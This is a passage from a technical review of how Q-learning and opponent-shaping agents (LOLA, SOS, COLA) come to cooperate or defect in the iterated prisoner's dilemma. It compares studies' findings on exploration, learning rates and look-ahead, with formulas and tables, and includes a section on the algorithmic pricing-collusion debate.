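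Each run started with estimates that favoured defection, 0.95 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An agent that tries cooperating alone earns −0.5 and lowers its estimate for cooperating, while its partner earns 2.5 and raises its estimate for defecting. To escape mutual defection, both have to try cooperating in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds at an exploration rate of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one such round raises the estimate for cooperating from 0.95 to 1, level with defecting. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises the estimate only to 0.96, and later attempts at cooperating alone lower it again.

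The table gives the share of runs that escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds, followed by the average payoff per round. In this game, the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate.

| Learning rate | Exploration 0.05 | Exploration 0.1 | Exploration 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0%, 1.00 | 0%, 1.00 | 0%, 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 6%, 1.03 | 20%, 1.06 | 86%, 1.04 |
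| 0.5 | 27%, 1.11 | 92%, 1.16 | 100%, 1.07 |

Agents that escape mutual defection can still fall back into it. At a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, nearly every run escaped, yet the agents cooperated with each other in only 16% of rounds and defected together in 73%. A path that Compte plots for these settings shows why. After a long spell of mutual defection, the agents happen to cooperate together around round 2,120, and their estimates rise. Then one agent's ranking of the two actions flips before the other's, and a disorganised phase begins in which one cooperates alone or both defect. Mutual defection now yields less than either agent expects, so it lowers the estimate for defecting and keeps the two actions' estimates nearly level. The agents may then switch back to cooperation together. But if they take too long, repeated mutual defection lowers the estimates to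 about 1, where it no longer yields less than they expect, and they get stuck defecting again.

Whether the two tables in this run show cooperation or defection depends on the round in which the run is stopped. With slower learners, the outcome over a run of this length depends almost entirely on the starting values. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, a pair that started with favourable estimates kept returning to cooperation after brief interruptions, while the pairs in the table that started with unfavourable estimates never escaped defection.

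Random payoffs, like exploration, can move agents out of mutual defection. Compte tested them at a learning rate of 0.1, again with an average payoff of 0 for cooperating alone. When both agents received the same random shocks, they cooperated together in 48% of rounds at an exploration rate of 0.05 but in only 8% at 0.2. A run of bad shocks during mutual defection lowers both agents' estimates of the payoff from defecting, so they switch to cooperating together without having to explore, and exploration mostly disrupts the cooperation that follows. When each agent received separate shocks, joint cooperation never exceeded 9% of rounds.

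The lack of memory lowers a learner's payoff even if its partner doesn't learn. Compte set one Q-learner against a fixed program resembling a slow, random TFT, which became hostile more often after the learner defected and stopped being hostile only after the learner cooperated. In one version of this task, the learner earned between 1.07 and 1.26 per round at the 12 combinations of learning and exploration rates tested, while always cooperating would have earned 1.75. It did worse because it could not see whether the program was currently hostile. Sandholm and Crites's learners, which could see recent moves, had no such difficulty with ordinary TFT.

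### A frontier across 150,000 settings

Agents that remember one round can learn the Pavlov strategy. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023; the Schäfer of Meylahn and Schäfer) simulated these agents under 150,000 combinations of settings, with 100 games per combination and a million rounds per game. The learning rate and the exploration rate each took ten values from 0.01 to 0.1, and the discount factor and payoffs also varied. All estimates started optimistically, at the value of cooperating forever.

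Schaefer read each pair's strategies off the final Q-tables. A pair counted as cooperative if it could recover from mutual defection and neither player got the sucker's payoff more than half the time. This excludes grim trigger. Most of the pairs that passed were two Pavlov players, two unconditional cooperators, or two players who alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Unconditional cooperators don't reciprocate and Pavlov does so only in part, so the share of cooperative pairs overstates the share of reciprocating ones.

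To predict where cooperation appears, Schaefer borrows a model of evolution. Imagine a large population in which a share $p$ plays grim trigger and everyone else always defects, and in which the more profitable strategy spreads. Rescale the payoffs so that $T=1$, $P=0$, $R=r$ and $S=-s$. The advantage of grim trigger over always defect is then

$$f(p) = p\,[\,r-(1-\gamma)\,] - (1-p)(1-\gamma)s.$$

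It is negative when few others play grim trigger and positive above some critical share $p^*$. Economists who study human players often use $p^*$ itself as a measure of how risky cooperation is. Schaefer also takes into account how strongly the population moves in each direction, by adding up the pull on each side of $p^*$:

$$E_C=\int_{p^*}^{1}p(1-p)f(p)\,dp, \qquad E_D=-\int_{0}^{p^*}p(1-p)f(p)\,dp.$$

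Cooperative pairs start to appear in the simulations when

$$\frac{E_C}{E_D} \approx \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K(\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

Schaefer estimated the factor $K(\alpha)$ from the simulations for each learning rate, and it increases with the rate. Across the grid, $K(\alpha)\varepsilon$ ranges from about 0.3 to 140. Faster learning and more exploration therefore both require payoffs that favour cooperation much more strongly. Nobody has derived the formula from the learning rule, so it only summarises the sweep and may fail outside it.

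The frontier is sharp only when the discount factor and the reward for cooperating comfortably exceed the minimum that grim trigger requires. Closer to that minimum, cooperation increases gradually, and some slow learners cooperate where the formula predicts defection. Starting from pessimistic estimates lowered the cooperation rates but left the frontier in roughly the same place, as did extending games to five million rounds at selected settings. The payoffs that favour cooperation between Q-learners also favour it between people. Across 24 versions of the game from laboratory experiments, the correlation between their cooperation rates was above 0.8.

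### Noise that helps agents leave defection

A low learning rate changes which starting points lead to cooperation, and it also averages out chance events. A simple sweep cannot separate these two effects. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, separated them by removing the chance events first. Their agents use Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. It values the next round by averaging over the agent's own partly random behaviour, whereas Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action. The agents play two games, in both of which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Defecting alone pays 1.5 and cooperating alone pays −0.2 in the first game, and the corresponding payoffs in the second are 1.25 and −0.25.

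Without noise, every update equals its exact average, and runs differ only in their starting values. If agents switch at once to the best response, at most one starting point in 64 leads to Pavlov, whatever the payoffs, discount factor or exploration rate. With gradual updates and a discount factor of 0.99, between 40% and 50% of 250 random starting points lead to Pavlov if the learning rate and exploration rate are both below about 0.1. Outside those ranges, more than half of the starting points lead to always defect.

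Barfuss and Meylahn then reintroduced noise by having the agents play 2,048 or 4,096 rounds between updates and learn from the averages of that batch, which still contain sampling error. The learning rate was 0.3 and the exploration rate 0.1. Across 1,000 runs from random starting values, the share at Pavlov rose steadily to more than 80%, even though this learning rate is well outside the region in which noise-free learners did best. The shares at always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, so runs were leaving these strategies for Pavlov.

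The result held up when the batch size varied from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and both rates varied from 0.003 to 0.3. In a large proportion of the combinations, almost every run was at Pavlov after two million rounds. Ordinary learning, which updates after every round, also led to almost constant cooperation in one example with an exploration rate of 0.01. It took about a million rounds, compared with about 100,000 for batch learning, so a shorter simulation of the same algorithm would have shown far less cooperation.

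Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that noise favours Pavlov because Pavlov withstands it better than other strategies do. They tested this only indirectly, through the rising and falling shares.

### Measuring time instead of final outcomes

Meylahn and Schäfer turned this explanation into a prediction. They kept exploration constant, because an algorithm in a changing market has to keep testing its alternatives. Such runs never settle, so they measured the fraction of time a pair of learners spends in each of its 256 strategy profiles (combinations of memory-one strategies).

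Suppose a pair of learners spends 70% of its time in Pavlov and 30% in always defect, in spells lasting millions of rounds. A snapshot at the end of one run then shows either reciprocity or defection, depending on when training stopped, so it doesn't describe the algorithm's overall behavior. Snapshots from many runs can recover the 70%, but only if every run lasts long enough that its starting values no longer affect the result.

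Meylahn and Schäfer checked whether the starting values still affected their results. At each setting they ran ten pairs for 200 million rounds. One pair started with optimistic values, one with pessimistic values, three with the exact values for always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov, and five with random values. They accepted a setting only if the share of time spent in each of the five most important strategy profiles differed by less than five percentage points across all ten runs. Settings with low learning and exploration rates often failed this test, especially when the discount factor was high. Their main sweep therefore uses learning and exploration rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 and discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85. Schaefer's agents learned and explored at rates of 0.1 or less and played 200 times fewer rounds, so their optimistic starting values probably still affected many of those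 runs. This would explain why pessimistic starting values produced less cooperation in Schaefer's simulations.

The prediction rests on their rule of thumb from the previous section, which compares the smallest gap between Q-values in each strategy. Without exploration, that gap is $P-S$ for always defect and $\gamma(R-P)-(T-R)$ for Pavlov. Exploration narrows Pavlov's gap, because a partner that sometimes acts at random punishes and forgives less reliably. With exploration included, Pavlov has the larger gap if

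$$\gamma > \frac{2\,[(T-R)+(P-S)]}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\big[\,2(R-P)-\varepsilon\,(R-P+T-S)\,\big]}.$$

For the payoffs in the shared-table example, the required discount factor rises from 0.25 to 0.31 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and to 0.40 at 0.2. The learning rate does not appear in the formula, but it affects how long the time shares take to settle.

To test the boundary, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and rates, with ten runs each. They called a combination cooperative if Pavlov, always cooperate and lose-shift (which they call anti-grim trigger) together took up more than half of the time spent in the five main profiles. They then scored the boundary by its macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy that weights the cooperative and defecting classes equally. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts defection scores at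 most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and moving it in either direction lowered the score. This is impressive accuracy for a formula that has no fitted constants and ignores differences in how much the estimates fluctuate.

The score depends on how one defines cooperation, however. Meylahn and Schäfer also classified the runs by the agents' moves. The boundary scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection filled more than half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation did. Even two Pavlov players spend some time in mutual defection when they explore, and allowing for this raised the latter score to between 0.7 and 0.9. Near and beyond the boundary, agents also spend a good deal of time with one cooperating and the other defecting, each equally often in either role. The formula therefore predicts when defection stops dominating,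 but is a weaker guide to when agents reciprocate, since always cooperate and lose-shift both count as successes.

### The dispute over vanishing exploration

Economists have debated the same question about pricing algorithms. As Meylahn and Schäfer describe the debate, Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) found that Q-learning sellers kept prices high through patterns of reward and punishment, which they interpreted as collusion. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, exploration declines over time until learning is effectively deterministic. Abada and Lambin (2023) identified this decline as a major cause of the high prices and argued that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of the learning process.

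The update rule could produce such an artefact. A seller updates its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. If undercutting earned little the few times the seller tried it, and the seller then stopped exploring, its low estimate for undercutting never changes. The high price then persists because the seller no longer tries undercutting, even if undercutting would go unpunished.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) applies the algorithm of Calvano and colleagues. Its index of collusion, based on profits in the last 100 periods, averages 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 and 0.65 at 0.95. If the threat of future punishment supports high prices, we would expect this increase. But at a discount factor of 0.1, a loss in the next period carries a tenth of the weight of a gain now, so threats can deter only small temptations. Some of the 0.20 probably has another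 cause.

Meylahn and Schäfer reply that Pavlov can dominate even if exploration never declines. Their agents keep trying defection for 200 million rounds, so they can't be cooperating out of ignorance of its rewards. This refutes the strong claim that cooperation between Q-learners requires exploration to vanish. It doesn't show that the punishments in the original pricing experiments were genuine, because the prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, while the sellers in those experiments could choose among many prices. The tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in which rivals responded to price increases almost as often as to price cuts, still count against inferring punishment from high prices. Meylahn and Schäfer don't call their result collusion, which they think would also require firms to have a reason to choose such algorithms.

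Compte's pricing experiment, a less favourable case, simulated two sellers without memory in the demand model of Calvano and colleagues, with a constant exploration rate of 0.1. The sellers were stuck at the competitive price 60% of the time and earned about 2.25 per round, compared with 1.97 in the competitive equilibrium and 3.53 at the joint maximum. Part of the gain over the competitive equilibrium came from exploration, since a random price is usually above the competitive one. Without memory, these sellers could not learn to punish a price cut, so the experiment is weak evidence about sellers that can.

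### One network for 900 agents

Agents in large populations often share a single neural network to save computation. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) places 900 agents on a 30×30 grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. One deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table, chooses every agent's move based on the previous moves of that agent and its neighbours. The network trains on the pooled experience of all the agents.

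Weng and Lee's agents instead choose between actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the estimated value of each action and on a temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, and a low one favours the action with the higher estimate. The temperature falls over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switch learning off and measure the share of cooperative moves over another 5,000 steps. They report the mean across 30 seeds for each combination of exploration strength and payoffs.

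Weng and Lee find that cooperation falls steadily as exploration during training increases, and that it falls sooner when the temptation to defect is larger and agents lose more by being exploited. The decline appears with every network size, memory capacity, discount factor, loss function and optimiser they tried, though these choices change how much the agents cooperate when exploration is weak. They also say that the learning rate does not affect the decline, but their appendix contains no test of this.

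They trace the decline to the network's value estimates. As exploration increases, the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrinks towards zero, while the values themselves stay bounded, so the network has converged but barely distinguishes between the two actions. They attribute this to the shared network having to fit experience from many neighbourhoods and different stages of training, with no input indicating the current stage. Adding both the current temperature and a signal of training progress to each agent's input removed the decline, and cooperation even rose slightly with exploration. Since these inputs leave the payoffs unchanged, the game's incentives alone probably don't explain the decline.

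Splitting the population into ten groups with separate networks gave a less clear result. The range of payoffs that supported cooperation partly recovered at high exploration, but Weng and Lee had to lower their cut-off for cooperation from 55% to 15% because the grouped agents cooperated much less overall.

The evaluation is also noisier than it looks, because the main results use a temperature of 0.1, at which an agent whose value estimates for two actions differ by 0.1 still chooses the worse one 27% of the time. A supplementary test is meant to remove this randomness by setting the temperature to 1, but in the study's formula a higher temperature makes choices more random. The study also counts cooperative moves without testing how agents respond to defection, so it shows that exploration reduces cooperation in this system but not how much of that cooperation was reciprocal.

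### Why the sweeps disagree

The table compares the direction of each effect over the range that the study covered.

| Study | Memory | Start and measurement | More exploration | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compte, fixed payoffs | None | Starts near defection; average over 10,000 rounds | Helps, then hurts | Helps |
| Schaefer | One round | Optimistic start; final tables after 1 million rounds | Hurts | Hurts |
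| Barfuss and Meylahn, without noise | One round | Random starts; final strategy | Hurts above about 0.1 | Hurts above about 0.1 |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | One round | Ten varied starts; time shares over 200 million rounds | Hurts | Does not move the predicted boundary |
| Weng and Lee | One round | Moves after training, with learning off | Hurts | Not reported |

Compte's result differs from the others, and the starting point explains much of the difference. Agents that begin in a defection trap need coincidences to escape, and both exploration and fast learning produce them. The same disturbances can only disrupt cooperation between agents that begin with optimistic estimates, because those agents have no trap to escape. If Compte had started every pair in cooperation and stopped after 10,000 rounds, exploration would probably have looked harmful at every rate. Longer exploration helped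 in Sandholm and Crites, which is compatible with the other sweeps because a longer schedule delays the end of exploration and does not necessarily leave more of it in the final strategy.

Noise can lead agents to Pavlov, a strategy that restores cooperation after a stray defection, but only if they remember the last round. In Compte's experiments, independent payoff noise left agents without memory defecting most of the time.

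Payoffs explain another part of the disagreement. By Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, with exploration close to zero, Pavlov outlasts always defect above a discount factor of 0.7 in one of Barfuss and Meylahn's games and 0.5 in the other. Barfuss and Meylahn used discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, well above both thresholds. Compte's payoffs give a threshold of 2, which no discount factor can reach, so even agents with memory should mostly defect in that game. The formula also fits the shared-table sweep of Bertrand and colleagues, in which no run cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.2. They count only departures from the preferred action, so their 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 here. At that rate the threshold is 0.76, above their discount factor of 0.6.

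For the standard payoffs of −1, −2, 0 and −3, the two formulas contradict each other. Meylahn and Schäfer's threshold is again 2, which predicts defection. In Schaefer's model, a discount factor of 0.96 gives a ratio $E_C/E_D$ of about 6,500. Even the fastest-learning, most exploratory agents in that sweep needed only about 3,400, so cooperative pairs should appear. Neither sweep covers this case, because Schaefer's rescaled reward for cooperation starts at 0.525, above the standard game's 0.5, and Meylahn and Schäfer stop at a discount factor of 0.85. The stability argument looks more trustworthy here, because at 0.96 defecting against Pavlov still gives a higher return than cooperating. But an optimistic pair that learns slowly might cooperate for a million rounds before learning this.

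## Opponent-shaping experiments with exact gradients

Pairs of independent learners nearly always end up defecting in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with the standard payoffs. With LOLA, the opponent-shaping method of Foerster and colleagues, most pairs that start from random policies learn to cooperate in the same game. In later experiments, cooperation disappeared when the look-ahead rate was too low, and learning could become unstable when it was too high.

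Most of these experiments use exact gradients, which the agents get by differentiating a formula for their expected discounted reward:

$$V^1 = p_0^\top (I-\gamma P)^{-1}\, r^1.$$

Here $p_0$ holds the probabilities of the four possible outcomes of the first round, $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from each outcome to the next, and $r^1 = (-1,-3,0,-2)$ lists agent 1's payoffs. Using exact gradients requires the strong assumption that each agent knows its partner's policy, payoffs and learning rule.

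### The LOLA update

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that encode the two policies, and let $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ denote derivatives with respect to each. An independent learner with learning rate $\delta$ changes $\theta^1$ by $\delta\,\nabla_1 V^1$, as if $\theta^2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes instead that its partner is about to take a gradient step $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V^2$, where $\eta$ is the look-ahead rate, and tries to raise the value it will have after that step. For a small step, this value is approximately

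$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2 V^2)^\top \nabla_2 V^1.$$

Differentiating the added term with respect to $\theta^1$ gives two corrections to the plain gradient. The anticipation term adjusts agent 1's policy to where the partner is heading. The shaping term reflects agent 1's influence on where the partner heads, and it is the only one that Foerster and colleagues keep. Multiplying by the learning rate gives their update:

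$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_1 V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V^1)^\top\, \nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2.$$

The correction multiplies how much agent 1 benefits from a change in the partner's policy by how much agent 1's policy affects the partner's gradient.

A stripped-down version of the game shows what this does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $y$ whatever happens, while agent 1 cooperates with probability $r$ after the partner cooperates and never after it defects. Agent 1 then cooperates in a share $ry$ of rounds, and the average payoffs per round are

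$$V^1 = -2 + 2y - ry, \qquad V^2 = -2 + 2ry - y.$$

The plain gradient for $r$ is $-y$. Returning cooperation costs agent 1 something and earns it nothing while $y$ is fixed, so an independent learner gives it up. But raising $r$ also raises the partner's gradient, $2r-1$, and agent 1 gains $2-r$ for each unit by which $y$ increases. The LOLA update for $r$ is therefore

$$\Delta r = \delta\,[\,-y + 2\eta(2-r)\,].$$

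At $r = y = 0.5$ the bracket equals $-0.5 + 3\eta$, so agent 1 becomes more reciprocal if the look-ahead rate $\eta$ is above 1/6 and less reciprocal if it is below. Once $r$ exceeds 1/2, the partner's own gradient favours cooperation, even if the partner is an independent learner.

LOLA's results inherently depend on the look-ahead rate $\eta$, because the correction vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero and LOLA becomes an independent learner. If independent learners come to defect from given starting policies, LOLA with a small enough $\eta$ will give practically the same result over a fixed number of updates.

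The learning rate $\delta$ multiplies both terms, so it doesn't change their relative size. As long as steps are small, $\delta$ sets the speed of learning and $\eta$ sets its direction. Doubling every payoff doubles the plain gradient but quadruples the correction, which changes the direction as much as doubling $\eta$ would. Foerster and colleagues' $V$ is a discounted sum, which at $\gamma = 0.96$ is 25 times the average per round. A look-ahead rate of 1 in their game therefore corresponds to about 25 in a game scored by averages, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

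### The original results

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind of learner. The agents used exact gradients in half of the experiments and estimated the derivatives from batches of 4,000 simulated games in the other half.

| Learners | Gradients | Mean reward per round | Standard deviation | "TFT" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Exact | −1.98 | 0.14 | 20.8% |
| Independent | Sampled | −1.98 | 0.00 | 20.0% |
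| LOLA | Exact | −1.06 | 0.19 | 81.0% |
| LOLA | Sampled | −1.17 | 0.34 | 66.4% |

The 20.8% in the last column can't be the share of independent pairs that learned to reciprocate, although the paper labels the column the probability that agents play TFT. That share of 50 runs would be 10.4, which isn't a whole number. And if a fifth of the pairs had earned −1 and the rest −2, the mean would be −1.8, not −1.98.

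Neither the paper nor the README of the code that Foerster and colleagues released defines the score. It probably measures agreement with TFT across the five situations that a memory-one policy covers. Two agents that always defect both move as TFT players would in just one of those situations, after mutual defection, which gives exactly 20%. On this reading 20% is what plain defection scores, and 81% means that LOLA pairs matched TFT in about four situations out of five, not that 81% of pairs learned it. (The score may average probabilities instead of counting matches, since 81.0% of 250 situations is not a whole number.)

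The final policies, which Foerster and colleagues plot for all 50 runs, are better evidence of reciprocity. The independent learners defect in every situation, while most LOLA agents play tit-for-tat.

In a separate experiment with a learning rate of 0.5, replacing one of two independent learners with a LOLA agent improved the outcome for both players. Two independent learners earned −1.99 each, while the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its independent partner −1.54. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order agent, which assumes that its partner is using LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, it earned −1.17 and its partner −1.14, so both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other.

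The paper does not state the look-ahead rate used for the main results. A follow-up paper with some of the same authors set both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate to 1 and described this as following the original.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

That follow-up, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, starts from a game in which shaping backfires. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and choose how hard to pedal, $x$ and $y$. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Independent learners stop at $x+y=1$, where the losses average zero. Each LOLA agent pedals harder in the expectation that the other will give way. With a single rate $\alpha$ for both learning and look-ahead, they stop at

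$$x+y = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the fixed point is $x+y = 4/3$ and the average loss is 4/9. Above $\alpha = 1/4$, the updates push $x+y$ away from the fixed point, so the agents never settle.

LOLA agents can leave an equilibrium that neither has a reason to leave, because the shaping term can be nonzero where the plain gradients are zero. Removing the shaping term gives an older method, LookAhead, which keeps the anticipation term and stays at such points. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) adds the shaping term back, multiplied by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at every step. It lowers $p$ whenever shaping would turn the update against LookAhead's direction. It also shrinks $p$ towards zero when the agents' combined gradient is shorter than a threshold $b$, as it is near an equilibrium.

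Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. At a stable fixed point, all gradients are zero and nearby gradients don't push the agents away. They also prove that, from random starting points, SOS almost never settles at certain unstable fixed points. The convergence theorem is local, so we can't use it to predict which equilibrium a random start will lead to or what share of starts will reach TFT. It also doesn't specify how small the learning rate must be, and the IPD experiment used a rate of 1.

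That experiment trained 300 pairs per method, with starting policies scattered around a 50% chance of cooperating. SOS and LOLA pairs mostly learned TFT and averaged close to −1 per round. LookAhead, independent learning and two other methods designed for stability mostly led to defection. Letcher and colleagues plot these results but don't report how many pairs reached TFT. LookAhead predicts the partner's next step just as LOLA does but ignores its own influence on that step, so its failure indicates that prediction alone does not produce reciprocity.

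SOS has its own hyperparameter, $b$, that could affect cooperation. Letcher and colleagues set it low in the IPD, at 0.1, to avoid poor fixed points. A higher $b$ weakens shaping over a wider area around every fixed point, including mutual defection. The convergence theorem holds for any $b$ between 0 and 1, but it does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate at every such value.

### When both agents shape

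LOLA agents assume that their partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents train together. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, attributed the behaviour in the tandem game partly to this mistake. An obvious remedy is higher-order LOLA, in which second-order agents assume a LOLA partner, third-order agents assume a second-order partner, and so on. If the updates converge as the order increases, both agents end up with correct beliefs about each other.

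Higher-order LOLA updates don't always converge as the order increases. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) works through an example in the tandem game with a learning rate of 1. Starting from $x=y=0$, an independent learner moves by 2, a LOLA agent by 6, a second-order agent by 14 and a third-order agent by 30. The steps grow because each agent responds to a larger predicted step with a still larger one of its own.

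Willi and colleagues' alternative, Consistent LOLA (COLA), avoids computing successively higher orders of LOLA. It trains two neural networks, one per agent, that take both agents' policies as input and output that agent's next update. Training minimises the mismatch between each update and the best shaping response to the other agent's update. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can still move agents away from stable fixed points, the problem that motivated consistency in the first place.

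In the IPD they compared two settings, again using one number for both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate.

| Method | Rate 0.03 | Rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Defection | TFT |
| SOS | Defection | TFT |
| Higher-order LOLA | Defection | Diverges |
| COLA | Defection | Near-optimal reward |
| Competitive gradient descent | Defection | Defection |

The last method makes each step an equilibrium of a simplified local game and does no shaping. LOLA, SOS and COLA defected at a rate of 0.03 and cooperated at a rate of 1, with the payoffs and discount factor unchanged. Raising the rate also made every learning step 33 times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead. The change from defection to cooperation could happen anywhere between the two rates.

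It is unclear whether COLA's agents reciprocate. Willi and colleagues write in their introduction that, unlike LOLA, COLA does not find tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but in their results they describe its policy as qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat, though noisier. The agents' near-optimal reward is not enough to tell, because agents that always cooperate with each other would earn it too. Pairing the trained agents with a constant defector would show whether they reciprocate.

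The IPD results also give little support to the idea that consistency produces cooperation. At a rate of 0.03, fourth-order LOLA's updates were almost perfectly consistent, with a mismatch of about one ten-millionth, yet higher-order LOLA still defected. At 1.0, COLA cooperated despite a mismatch of 1.06, which Willi and colleagues acknowledge is high compared with other games. They conclude that COLA converges over a wider range of rates than LOLA, but that evidence comes from other games. In the IPD at 1.0, plain LOLA did at least as well as COLA.

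### A proof of divergence at high rates

The Hamiltonian game is the clearest case of too much look-ahead. One player controls $x$ and has loss $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and has loss $-xy$. Letcher shows that this game is equivalent to matching pennies, with $x$ and $y$ measuring how far each player's chance of choosing heads is from one half. The only equilibrium is at $x=y=0$, and independent learners spiral away from it at any learning rate.

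A LOLA agent that controls $x$ expects its partner to move $y$ by $\alpha x$. Its loss after that step will be $x(y+\alpha x)$, so it follows the gradient $y + 2\alpha x$. SOS scales the shaping half of the added term by $p$, which gives $y + (1+p)\alpha x$. Write $k = 1+p$, so that $k=2$ for LOLA and $k$ lies between 1 and 2 for SOS. One update by both agents takes $(x,y)$ to

$$\big((1-k\alpha^2)x - \alpha y,\;\; (1-k\alpha^2)y + \alpha x\big).$$

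Squaring and adding the coordinates shows that this step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-k\alpha^2)^2 + \alpha^2$. If $\alpha > 1$, then $k\alpha^2$ is at least $\alpha^2$, which is above 1, so the factor is at least

$$(\alpha^2-1)^2+\alpha^2 = 1 + \alpha^2(\alpha^2-1) > 1.$$

The agents therefore move further from the equilibrium with every step, whatever values of $p$ SOS chooses, unless they start exactly at the equilibrium. For LOLA alone, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1 - 3\alpha^2 + 4\alpha^4$, which exceeds 1 when $\alpha$ is above about 0.87. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent linear updates always move the agents closer. At $\alpha = 1$, these updates cut the squared distance to 2/9 of its value at each step, while LOLA doubles it.

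The theorem uses one number for two settings, and separating them changes the picture. With learning rate $\delta$ and look-ahead rate $\eta$, the same calculation for LOLA shows that the agents approach the equilibrium only if

$$\delta < \frac{4\eta}{1+4\eta^2}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.5, the look-ahead rate must be between about 0.13 and 1.87 for the agents to converge. With less look-ahead they spiral outward like independent learners, and with more they overshoot. A high look-ahead rate is safe in this game if the learning rate is low enough, so the divergence above 1 comes as much from large steps as from looking too far ahead. The game is zero-sum and has no cooperative outcome, so its results don't show where the limits are in the IPD, where LOLA works at a rate of 1.

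### Varying the look-ahead rate alone

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, held the learning rate at 1 and tried seven look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100, with 100 runs of 1,000 updates at each. In the main experiments, the agents play the prisoner's dilemma once rather than repeatedly, but each can predict the other's move and respond to the prediction. To stop them from predicting each other's predictions forever, each must ignore its partner with a probability of at least one in a thousand. An agent can reciprocate by cooperating if it predicts cooperation and defecting if it predicts defection.

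LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate far below the learning rate always defected, as independent learners did. Cooperation became more likely as the look-ahead rate increased and was almost certain at about 3. At still higher rates it became less reliable but remained the most likely outcome. Mutual cooperation yields 30 and mutual defection 10. Pairs with look-ahead rates of 1, 3 and 10 averaged 28.8, 29.8 and 29.0, while pairs with a rate of 30 averaged 23.9.

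Hutter repeated the sweep in an IPD with the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.99 and found a similar pattern. Mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome at look-ahead rates between roughly 1 and 10.

Hutter describes the lower limit by comparing the look-ahead rate with the learning rate. But the learning rate was always 1, so the sweep doesn't show whether the ratio or the look-ahead rate itself sets the limit. It is probably the look-ahead rate, because the learning rate multiplies both terms of the LOLA formula. The IPD runs of Willi and colleagues also suggest this, since the agents defected even though both rates were 0.03. Setting the look-ahead rate to the partner's true learning rate, a seemingly natural choice, therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. Payoff scale also matters, and Hutter chose large payoffs to make the effect of the partner's next step noticeable.

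Another of Hutter's experiments tested whether independent learners can keep reciprocity if they start with it. The agents initially cooperated about 95% of the time when they predicted that their partner would cooperate, and about 5% of the time when they predicted defection. Independent learners cooperated at first but stopped after a few hundred updates. Against a partner that nearly always reciprocates, unconditional cooperation earns a slightly higher reward than reciprocity because it avoids accidental retaliation. Each agent therefore drifts towards unconditional cooperation, which removes the other's reason to cooperate. LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 1 stayed cooperative for all 1,000 updates. This shows that shaping can preserve reciprocity as well as help agents find it, so starting independent learners with reciprocity is not a full substitute for shaping.

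The random seed still affects which agent does slightly better. In cooperating pairs with both rates at 1, one agent usually ended up more forgiving, and the other took advantage by occasionally defecting when it ignored its prediction. Small differences in the starting policies determined which was which. Their payoffs were close, at 29.2 and 28.7.

LOLA agents gained little from using a higher look-ahead rate than their partners. An agent with a rate of 3 earned 29.4, while its partner with a rate of 1 earned 29.6. In the game of chicken, though, where two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves, an agent with a rate of 3 could often force a partner with a rate of 1 to give way. When both agents used high rates and the first-order approximation from the derivation above, each expected the other to swerve and they crashed. Hutter's agents avoided crashing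 when they used LOLA without the approximation, and Willi and colleagues found the same. How a researcher implements LOLA can therefore matter as much as the rate, at least in chicken.

### How wide the band is

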